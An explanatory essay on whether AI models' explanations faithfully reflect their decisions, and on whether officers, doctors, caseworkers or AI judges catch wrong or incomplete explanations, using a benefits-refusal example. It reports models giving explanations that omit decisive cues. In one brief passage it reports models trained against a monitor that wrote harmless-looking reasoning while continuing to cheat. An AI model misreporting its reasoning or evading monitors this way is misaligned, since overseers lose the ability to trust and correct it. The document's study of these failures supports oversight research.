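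Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unfaithfulness rates of 75% in one study and 0.04% in another are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of the answers a cue had changed and the second is a share of all the pairs. Young's data allow a fairer comparison for DeepSeek R1. His cues changed about 41% of its answers, and roughly a quarter of those traces did not acknowledge the cue, so R1 changed its answer without acknowledging the cue on about 10% of all the prompts with a cue. This is still far more than its 0.37% in the second study. Ordinary questions often contain nothing as strong as a planted cue, which is good news for routine use.

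The low figures leave out a lot, though, because reversing a question reveals a bias towards yes or no but not a factor that pushes both answers towards the same decision. A fraud marker in the file, for example, could lead the system to answer yes to "Should we refuse this claim?" and no to "Should we approve it?", which are consistent answers. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also acknowledge that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and that this could produce some of the contradictions without any rationalising.

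Officers can use the method themselves. If a system gives good reasons to refuse a claim and, in a new conversation, equally good reasons to approve it, neither set of reasons deserves much trust.

### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model's computation involves a huge number of interacting influences, and any readable account has to leave most of them out, so omitting a hint does not make the stated reasons false.

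They tested whether models omit the cue merely for brevity by asking for many explanations of the same answer. If brevity is the reason, more attempts should eventually produce a mention. When the cue was a professor's suggestion, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90% for one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, but below 50% for the other two small models. When the cue was fake metadata, or black squares marking the suggested answer, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three.

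The 90% is less reassuring than it looks, because the officer normally gets a single explanation. A model that mentioned the cue in only one explanation out of eight would mention it at least once in 16 independent attempts about 88% of the time. Asking for several explanations could still be worthwhile in an important case, because one mention of a fraud marker among 16 would be a reason to check the file.

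Their other main experiment is stronger evidence for the objection. They selected reasoning that a model had written after seeing a cue but that did not mention the cue, then gave it to the model with the original, cue-free question. In many settings the model became more likely to choose the cued answer. The cue had shaped the reasoning, which in turn affected the answer. So the stated reasons were not always added after the decision, and an overseer who finds a mistake in them may have found part of what caused the output.

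The AI judge that looked for mentions of the cue in this study was inaccurate. Of the mentions it reported, 36% were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained none of the cue's words, and reached the same conclusions.

They are right that an omission does not prove that the rest of an explanation is false, let alone that the model meant to deceive anyone. For the reliance defence, however, an incomplete explanation can do as much harm as a false one. The three sentences about the claimant's deposits may have been accurate, and the deposits may even have contributed to the refusal, but the officer still needed to know about the marker.

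### How much a silent explanation lowers the risk

Suppose a hidden factor, such as an outdated fraud marker, drives 10% of a system's decisions. If an officer reads an explanation that does not mention the factor, the chance that it drove this decision falls below 10%, but how far depends on the acknowledgement rate.

If the factor drove 100 of 1,000 decisions and the model's explanations mentioned it in a quarter of those 100, 75 explanations would leave it out. The explanations for the other 900 decisions wouldn't mention it either, so the factor would have driven 75 of the 975 decisions whose explanations don't mention it, or 7.7%. If the explanations mentioned it in 90 of the 100 cases, that share would fall to 10 of 910, or 1.1%.

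If the factor drives a share *p* of decisions and the model acknowledges it in a share *a* of those, the probability that it drove a decision whose explanation does not mention it is *p*(1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *pa*). This assumes the model never cites the factor for a decision it did not affect.

Whether the officer reads the reasoning trace or only the final answer can matter more than the choice of model. In Young's companion paper, keywords appeared in 87.8% of the traces and 32.8% of the final answers. If those were true acknowledgement rates, finding no mention of the cue in the trace would reduce the risk from 10% to 1.3%, but finding none in the answer would reduce it only to 6.9%. With a model like GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers never mentioned the cue, the risk would stay at 10% however carefully the officer read the answer.

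An explanation that does mention the factor is much more informative. On the same assumption, it identifies one of the 100 affected decisions and gives the officer a specific warning to follow up.

These figures come from cues that researchers invented for quizzes, so the acknowledgement rate for a real fraud marker could be well above or below any of them. An office that had not measured its own rate would not know which of these calculations applied to it. At 50,000 decisions a year and an acknowledgement rate of one in four, 3,750 people would receive a decision that the marker had caused, with an explanation that did not mention it.

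## Comparing a model's explanation with its internal computation

Hint experiments examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who have the model's files can also trace how it computed an answer and compare this with the explanation it gave. The best-known example uses a simple arithmetic problem.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it described the usual school method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens.

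The model had run two calculations in parallel. One produced a rough total of about 92. The other used something like a memorised table to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Claude's explanation was right that the model had combined the 6 and the 9, but it described carrying where the tracing showed a rough estimate.

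A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore built a substitute for the model's neurons out of 30 million components called features. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The researchers ran the problem through the substitute, mapped which features had activated which others, and removed the features that contributed little to the answer.

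Such a map describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers changed features in the real model and watched the output. In one test, Claude predicted the year 1995 for a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The memorised table therefore helps to cause the model's answers.

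Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arose because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, written by people who did carry the one. It learned to add as training adjusted the network towards correct answers, and nothing in that process made its explanations match its method.

This evidence comes from one sum on an old model. The researchers got satisfying results on only about a quarter of their prompts and published the successes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same kinds of addition features in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, so this way of adding is not unique to Claude. That result doesn't show how Llama would describe its method.

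The mismatch was also harmless, because anyone can confirm the answer by carrying the one. In a more worrying example, the team gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model's written working gave a cosine as 0.8, but the tracing showed that the model had worked backwards from the 4 to get that figure. A reader who did not recalculate the cosine would have mistaken the invented figure for evidence that the answer was 4.

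### Four requirements for a faithful explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four requirements for a faithful explanation. Claude's account of how it adds numbers meets only one of them if we apply them strictly.

| Requirement | What it means | Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a stated step would affect the answer | Fails, because Claude gave the answer before it wrote any steps |
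| Causal dependence | The answer results from the stated reasoning and not from something else | Fails, because the answer came from the estimate and the memorised table |
| Completeness | The explanation includes every critical cause | Fails, because it leaves out the estimate |
| Soundness | The reasoning is correct by the standards of its field | Passes, because carrying the one is a correct method |

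Barez and colleagues treat the case more leniently, as a failure of completeness only. In their view, the explanation could still be causally relevant if the written steps measurably affected the answer. That might be true if the model wrote the steps first, and researchers could then test it by changing "carried the 1" to "carried nothing" and seeing whether the answer fell to 85. In the exchange that Lindsey and colleagues describe, however, the model gave the answer first.

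An explanation is complete if it includes all the causes that mattered, even if it leaves out most of what happened inside the model. This partly answers Zaman and Srivastava's objection that any readable account has to omit most influences. A fraud marker that reverses a decision is critical by any standard, so a complete explanation has to mention it.

Soundness fits poorly with the other three requirements and works better as a test of a justification. Barez and colleagues say it is not strictly required, since a model may reason badly and report this accurately, but they then call all four requirements necessary. Soundness is also the only one an overseer can check just by reading. The benefits officer found the reasoning sound but could not tell that it was incomplete. Germany's plausibility check can miss omissions in the same way.

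Rerunning a claim without the fraud marker can show whether the marker affected the result, but a rerun could not show how Claude adds, because the prompt contains nothing to remove. Barez and colleagues say that only an examination of the model's internals can detect such shortcuts. Most overseers can accept this limit, because the legal question is usually which facts decided a claim, not how the system did the arithmetic. The hidden method would matter if it failed on unusual cases that the stated method would get right.

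### Why explanations and computation differ

Barez and colleagues argue that the design of language models makes faithful explanations difficult. These models carry out many calculations at once, whereas a written explanation presents one step after another. To divide 24 by 3, a model may simultaneously recall the answer, recognise 24 from the eight times table and compute the division. An explanation that describes long division covers at most one of these methods.

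A model can also have more than one route to the same answer, so removing one may not change the answer. In one experiment, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. In other work, researchers found that when they blocked one route inside a model, another could take over.

Rerunning a claim without the fraud marker can mislead the office if other evidence would also lead the system to refuse the claim. Suppose the marker and the unexplained deposits are each enough for a refusal. The system will still refuse the claim when only the marker is removed, and the office might wrongly conclude that the system does not use the marker. The office should also rerun the claim without the deposits, and then without both.

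Much of this evidence comes from small models, such as the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Barez and colleagues expect the problem to persist in larger models because they share the same basic design. But parallel computation explains omissions better than false statements. The explanation "I estimated the total and looked up the last digit" is short, sequential and true, so Claude's failure to give it fits better with Lindsey and colleagues' view that models learn to explain and to calculate separately.

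If they are right, better training might help, but the wrong training could make explanations worse. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The models learned to write such reasoning but continued to cheat.

### When the written reasoning does real work

Some researchers reply that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A model might reach a correct diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, then explain it using textbook medicine. The doctor can still check that explanation. Barez and colleagues accept this but worry that doctors will trust such explanations too much, and that the explanations could hide systematic errors in the matching.

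Other researchers argue that written reasoning is more faithful when a model cannot do the task without it. On a hard problem, the model writes an intermediate result and uses it in the next step, so the text is part of the computation. A plan is also harder for a model to hide if the model must write it out. Barez and colleagues think this is true of some tasks but want evidence for each one, because a model may use its written reasoning to reach the answer on one problem but not on another.

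A model may also need to write text before answering without needing the content of that text. Some models solved more problems when researchers let them write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Models trained on corrupted reasoning have performed about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. The extra text may simply let the model do more computation.

A benefits office could test whether the model needs its reasoning by switching the reasoning off. If the system decides simple claims just as accurately without it, the model did not need the reasoning for those claims. The model might still need the reasoning to reconcile two years of bank statements. Even then, the officer would benefit only if the office could show its staff the reasoning trace.

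Barez and colleagues suggest that legal liability for a user's reliance on an unfaithful explanation could depend on whether the reasoning was causally relevant and whether it misled the user, though they do not try to settle who is liable. They argue that publicity about unfaithful explanations makes the risk foreseeable, so providers should disclose and reduce it. The same publicity, like awareness training, could weaken an overseer's defence.

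An overseer might cite evidence that specialists make the same mistake, but this would not show that the overseer was careful. Barez and colleagues had an AI model classify 1,000 papers that used written reasoning. The model classified 21.7% as depending on that reasoning being faithful, including 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. These figures are probably too high, because a person who checked a sample of 100 papers rejected the classification for 10 that the model had put in this group.

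### Whether models can report their own internal states

A model that could observe its own computation might explain itself better than Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Several teams have tested for this ability by altering a model's activations (its internal numbers) and asking whether it detects the change.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations associated with text in capital letters and added them to Claude Opus 4.1 during an unrelated conversation. The model reported an injected thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It noticed the injection before its own text could have revealed it. Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time under the best settings, and Lindsey stresses that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Even in successful cases, the model added details that nobody could verify.

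Models may be able to detect more than they report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections and never reported one that had not happened. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to deny having internal states, so they disabled the mechanism that makes it refuse requests. The model then detected 63.8% of injections, but it also falsely reported one in 7.3% of the trials without an injection.

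Researchers therefore learn almost nothing from a "no" by the unmodified model. If they inject something in half of the trials, a "no" lowers the chance that a given trial had an injection only from 50% to 47% (0.892 ÷ (0.892 + 1)).

A model that correctly answers "yes" when asked whether a concept was injected into its activations may only have detected that something was unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt, rather than a change to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, although they had been instructed to distinguish the two.

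In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked the open model OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered internally. It was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the start of the network, but only 37.7% when they made it a few layers later. Guessing would give 11.1%. However, a simple classifier could identify the sentence from the activations with 37.2% accuracy even before the model was trained. Since the change leaves a trace that is easy to read, a model could find it without being able to inspect the rest of its computation or explain why it refused a claim.

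Other studies examine models' reports about their decisions, which are closer to what an overseer needs. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) trained models to give particular weights to different attributes when making choices. The models could report these weights accurately, and further training improved their reports, including those about other kinds of decision. Singh and colleagues note that the models may have been recalling stored knowledge of their own habits instead of observing a decision as they made it. Such knowledge would still be useful to an office, for example if it showed that the office's system habitually gives fraud markers a lot of weight.

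In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to predict what the original would answer if a hint were removed from the prompt. The copy was completely right in 8.9% of cases before this training and 83.4% after. A different model with the same training reached only 58.1%, which suggests that a model has some advantage in explaining itself.

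A benefits office could train a copy of its system to predict the effect of removing a fraud marker, but it would first have to rerun many claims to create the training examples. For a single important claim, rerunning that claim without the marker would be simpler. The copy would be more useful for screening thousands of claims for many possible influences. Li, Guo and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods.

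The most encouraging results about ordinary explanations come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions of people and asked for predictions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other AI models then had to guess what the first model would say about a similar person, with and without reading its explanation. The researchers measured the share of wrong guesses that the explanations corrected:

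(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanations have corrected a third of the errors. For every model tested, the explanations corrected between 11% and 37% of the errors, so they contained information about how the models decide.

Most of that information was available to outsiders, though. An explanation from a different model that had given the same answer helped almost as much. The Claude models' own explanations corrected 30.2% of the errors, and those from other models corrected 28.0%.

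Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every model reading them guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It did nothing, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered into the men. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes average cases and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. It may also not give enough assurance to an officer who must defend a single refusal.

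### Human experts also misreport their reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in 1977 in which people confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably had not caused them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses these findings alongside the research on AI. A tax lawyer might reject a scheme because it resembles one that ruined an earlier client, yet sincerely believe that the reason was a statute. Courts let clients rely on that lawyer, so it may seem unfair to demand a faithful explanation from an AI.

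One reply is that the law never depended on the lawyer's self-knowledge. None of the three parts of the *Neonatology* test requires advisers to describe their own thinking correctly. The law relies more on a licence the lawyer can lose, a client who can sue, and questioning under oath. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that human experts in critical fields can be checked against documents and licensing, while people often use a model's reasoning without any such check.

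Cross-examination can expose a false fact, a gap in an argument or a hidden fee, but it cannot reveal a cause that the witness does not know about. Nisbett and Wilson's participants, for example, were not lying. The objection is therefore partly right. Courts do not generally require people's explanations to be faithful before relying on them, and it would be odd to require this of AI when a good justification is enough.

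An AI's explanation lacks most of the safeguards that make up for a human expert's poor insight into their own reasoning. No professional body can strike the model off, and its vendor has not vouched for the particular answer. If the overseer questions the model, its replies may also misrepresent how it reached that answer. The overseer therefore needs some other reason to trust the output, such as tests on similar cases or a separate check of the facts.

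AI may eventually be easier to check than a human official. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that US courts have long reviewed agencies' procedures because judges struggle to assess technical decisions. It quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted during deliberations over *Chevron*, a case about emissions, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo thinks AI could help courts and the public examine the assumptions behind agencies' technical decisions. More speculatively, he suggests that better tools for looking inside models might allow kinds of checking that are impossible with human administrators.

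An office can already make part of this comparison by removing a fraud marker from a claim and having the AI system decide it again, a hundred times if necessary. An official who has seen the marker can't forget it on request. Tracing the system's internal computation is much harder, and only the provider can do it for a closed model.

An officer could hardly defend a refusal by saying that someone could have traced the model's computation if nobody had done so. The ISION managers lost because they had not asked for an independent review, although they could have.

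Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. An officer could cite such an audit as evidence of competence that does not depend on the system's own explanations. The audit would have to cover the version that drafted the decision, because a provider can replace the model while the officer's screen looks the same.

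## Can reviewers catch a wrong or incomplete explanation?

An audit can show how often a system is wrong, but an officer must still decide whether to sign a particular refusal, often after reading only the explanation. Reading it protects claimants only if people who read explanations reject more wrong outputs than people who don't. Researchers use the term overreliance for accepting a wrong output that one could have caught. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it by what people do, so a programmer who distrusts a model but accepts its insecure code has still overrelied on it.

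### Explanations that make checking easier

By 2022, experiments had repeatedly found that explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong AI answers, and some found that they made the problem worse. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suspected that those explanations had been too much work to check (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). In a reading comprehension task, for example, checking the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. The researchers predicted that explanations would help when checking them was much easier than doing the task alone.

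In one experiment, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong a fifth of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no difference to how many wrong suggestions participants accepted. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take a long time to solve by hand, participants who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

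The project had five studies and 731 participants in total. In the later studies, the researchers varied how hard the explanation was to follow, for instance by writing the route as a list of moves. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

A benefits system could make its refusals easier to check by citing the page and line of the bank statement for each deposit. But Vasconcelos and colleagues designed every wrong suggestion to have a visible flaw, the line through the wall. The refusal caused by the fraud marker had no such flaw, because the deposits it described were real.

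### Explanations written by language models

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional model called Theta. They prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and varied whether each came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made participants more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

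Participants also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. A reader who looked only for contradictions, one of the things Germany's plausibility check is meant to find, would have passed the other nine.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a study in which high school graduates judged a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problem themselves, as is usually the case when someone consults an expert. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

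| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence is weak. Each format had 25 participants, who together made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a drop from 53% to 47% could easily be chance. Participants who saw the reasoning trace judged as many answers correctly overall as those who saw the arguments, but did so by accepting more answers, both right and wrong. Still, asking a system for the best argument against its own refusal takes an officer almost no effort, and it might raise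 a question that nobody has put to the claimant.

### Evidence next to the answer

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people assess claims better when they can read the AI's sources. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict and stated its certainty as a percentage. The verdict was wrong for half of the claims. Participants could open the two documents behind the verdict in the same window, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

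One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third got no real explanation. Overall, participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They accepted 39% of the wrong verdicts with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and 36% with neither, but these differences could be due to chance.

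The explanations reduced how much people read. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received explanations, a medium-sized effect. People who trusted the system more also used the documents less, so they were less likely to look for the mistakes they were prone to accept. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly cites earlier studies in which people who viewed AI favourably overrelied on it more.

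Most participants in this experiment opened the documents, whereas Warren and colleagues report that participants in Kim and colleagues' study followed the links only 22–28% of the time. Putting the documents in the same window probably helped, which fits the maze results. But every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how many more mistakes people would have accepted without them. Participants also faced no penalty for choosing "more research", while an officer who chooses it has a longer queue the next day.

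The participants did not know who had written the documents, and some took statistics as a sign that the source was respectable. An officer could likewise find a refusal more convincing because it lists exact amounts and dates.

### Doctors and caseworkers

Professionals know more than online volunteers, but a source can mislead them too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the system's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

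The doctors also judged whether each source supported the system's answer. In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the system's was wrong. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, so doctors who were already unsure may have been readier to see support. Following a supportive source was also sensible in general, because the system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated the sources found support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. Sources may have had better results in Kim and colleagues' experiment because the researchers had vetted them for quality.

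A doctor who opened a source, thought it supported the advice and followed the advice would look careful to a court considering a reliance defence, but the doctors in the experiment most often gave up a right answer in this situation.

Agreeing with a wrong AI output is not always overreliance, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists saw a wrong AI prediction 120 times. Their final diagnosis matched it in 93 cases. In 81 of those cases they had also been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 they had changed a correct diagnosis.

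*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the benefits office. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food benefits but do not decide their claims. They answered 45 hard questions about the rules, some alone and the others with a chatbot's suggestion for each question. The researchers varied the number of wrong suggestions from none to 21.

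Caseworkers who worked alone answered 49% of questions correctly, and those with the best chatbots did 27 percentage points better. But on questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, seeing it lowered accuracy by 18 points from a baseline of 38%. On easy questions, which three-quarters of caseworkers could answer alone, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, whatever its quality. An overseer's testimony that a system had seemed reliable for months would therefore be weak evidence of its competence.

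Gosciak and colleagues tested suggestions and did not compare kinds of explanation, but the evidence from medicine about explanations is not encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one experiment in which visual explanations did not undo the harm from a biased system's advice, and another in which explanations written by a language model made doctors agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

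### AI judges and the null characters

An office could have a second AI review every explanation, since it can read a whole file in seconds and does not tire. Li and colleagues tested this with analyses of possible security holes in computer code. They gave three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1) the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The models' majority vote determined whether each analysis counted as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

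Human reviewers found 34 of the analyses incorrect. The AI judges labelled only four of those incorrect, and they used "partially correct" more than twice as often as the humans did. For one of the three models that wrote the analyses, the judges' labels matched the human labels 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. When the researchers told the judges to quote code as evidence for each part of a claim, the judges accepted almost nothing.

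The null-character example from the introduction shows how a reviewer can miss a false explanation. A model wrongly claimed that a program reserved too little memory. The program measures a text, reserves enough memory for two copies plus one end marker, and then writes the copies one after the other.

Suppose the input is "cat", a null character and then "dog". The measuring function stops at the null and counts three characters, so the program reserves 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 bytes. The first copying function also stops at the null and writes "cat" and an end marker, which take four bytes. The second replaces that end marker with another "cat" and adds a new end marker, bringing the total to seven bytes. The program never copies "dog", so the result fits.

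The model's explanation was correct that the measuring function would miss "dog", but it relied on the false assumption that the copying functions would not miss it too. A reviewer who knows the first point is true may accept the assumption without checking it. Running the program on this input would show that the predicted overflow does not happen.

An independent human expert who saw the same material as the AI judges agreed moderately well with the original human labels, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judges scored about 0.15. Li and colleagues expect newer models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to be better judges, so the result of 4 in 34 is probably too pessimistic for late 2026. An office that wants to rely on an AI reviewer could test it on 100 old drafts with known mistakes and count how many it catches.

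### A housing refusal with two grounds

The explanation in the null-character example was false, but a true explanation can also mislead. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, explains that the family's assets are too high and cites the right regulation, but doesn't mention the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

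A reviewer who checks each stated reason would compare the assets with the limit, look up the regulation and find both correct. Nothing in the explanation points to the home. Checking the stated reasons can show whether they are correct, but not whether a second ground is missing.

To work out whether the family would get the housing if it fixed the stated problem, the reviewer has to apply all the rules again with the assets below the limit, and then finds that the home is also a reason for refusal. In general, fixing what an explanation mentions can reverse a refusal only if the explanation mentions at least one fact from every ground that is enough for refusal on its own. If two grounds depend on the same fact, mentioning that fact covers both.

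Arunkumar V tested 20 models on seven sets of rules, including US rules on food benefits, housing and student aid, and used a program to work out exactly which explanations would help. Three AI judges then rated a sample of the explanations. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84–89% of the explanations one of the top two marks. On that question, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, rated a helpful explanation above an unhelpful one only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, it did so 97% of the time. A weaker judge reached only 67% on the same question, so asking the right question is not enough unless the reviewer is also capable.

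The strongest models seldom wrote such explanations. Their explanations would have helped in 92–99% of the refusals with several grounds, though the average fell to 84% when there were four or more grounds. Smaller models did much worse, but most improved considerably when the prompt asked for every rule that caused the refusal. Asking three small models what the person should change made little difference.

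In this study, written rules made the decision and the models only explained it. The benefits system's use of the fraud marker may not appear in any rule, so a judge who reads the rules could not find it. The officer could still apply the same idea by adding an explanation of the deposits to a copy of the claim and rerunning it. If the system still refuses the claim, its own explanation is incomplete. Unlike a rerun without the marker, this test does not require the officer to suspect the marker first.

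The test can also miss an omission. Suppose the system refuses a claim only when it has both a fraud marker and unexplained deposits, but its explanation mentions only the deposits. The explanation would pass because accounting for the deposits would reverse the decision, even though the marker was equally necessary. Of the explanations that passed Arunkumar V's test, 23% were incomplete.

### What checking costs

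The more successful checks compared the explanation with something outside it, such as the maze, a reliable source, the running program or the full set of rules. How much work this takes depends on the kind of error. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, which are present in the text, from errors of omission. A lawyer can look up an invented case in minutes, but can find an important case missing from an AI-written brief only by redoing the research the AI was supposed to save. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot find errors of omission "even in principle".

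That conclusion is a little too strong, because rerunning a changed claim can reveal some omissions without a full reassessment. A second AI could also repeat the legal research with little effort, and the lawyer could compare the two lists of cases. Neither method would reveal a case that both systems had missed.

Penalties give people a reason to do the work of checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking AI-written briefs because court sanctions have made not checking worse for them than checking. But Williams cites a database of more than 2,293 incidents of AI inventions in legal matters, so the threat of sanctions does not deter everyone. Sanctions also don't make omissions easier to find.

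The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion is more flexible. Williams explains that it lets lawyers do less checking if earlier tests of the tool give them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". He objects that good evidence of this kind hardly exists for legal AI, and that the rules leave the testing to people with little capacity for it, such as legal aid programmes. A large benefits agency is better placed to test a tool because it has thousands of past decisions to test it on.

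Suppose an officer needs 40 minutes to assess a claim from scratch and five minutes to read an AI draft. Doing both would take 45 minutes per claim, longer than working without the system. Reading every draft but reassessing only one claim in 20 would take an average of seven minutes per claim. If the system makes 1,000 mistakes in 50,000 decisions a year, these checks would catch about 50 of them.

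The 50 mistakes are more useful if they have something in common. For example, if most of them involve fraud markers, and 1,500 claims a year have a fraud marker, the office could reassess all 1,500 in 1,000 hours. Reassessing all 50,000 claims would take more than 33,000 hours.
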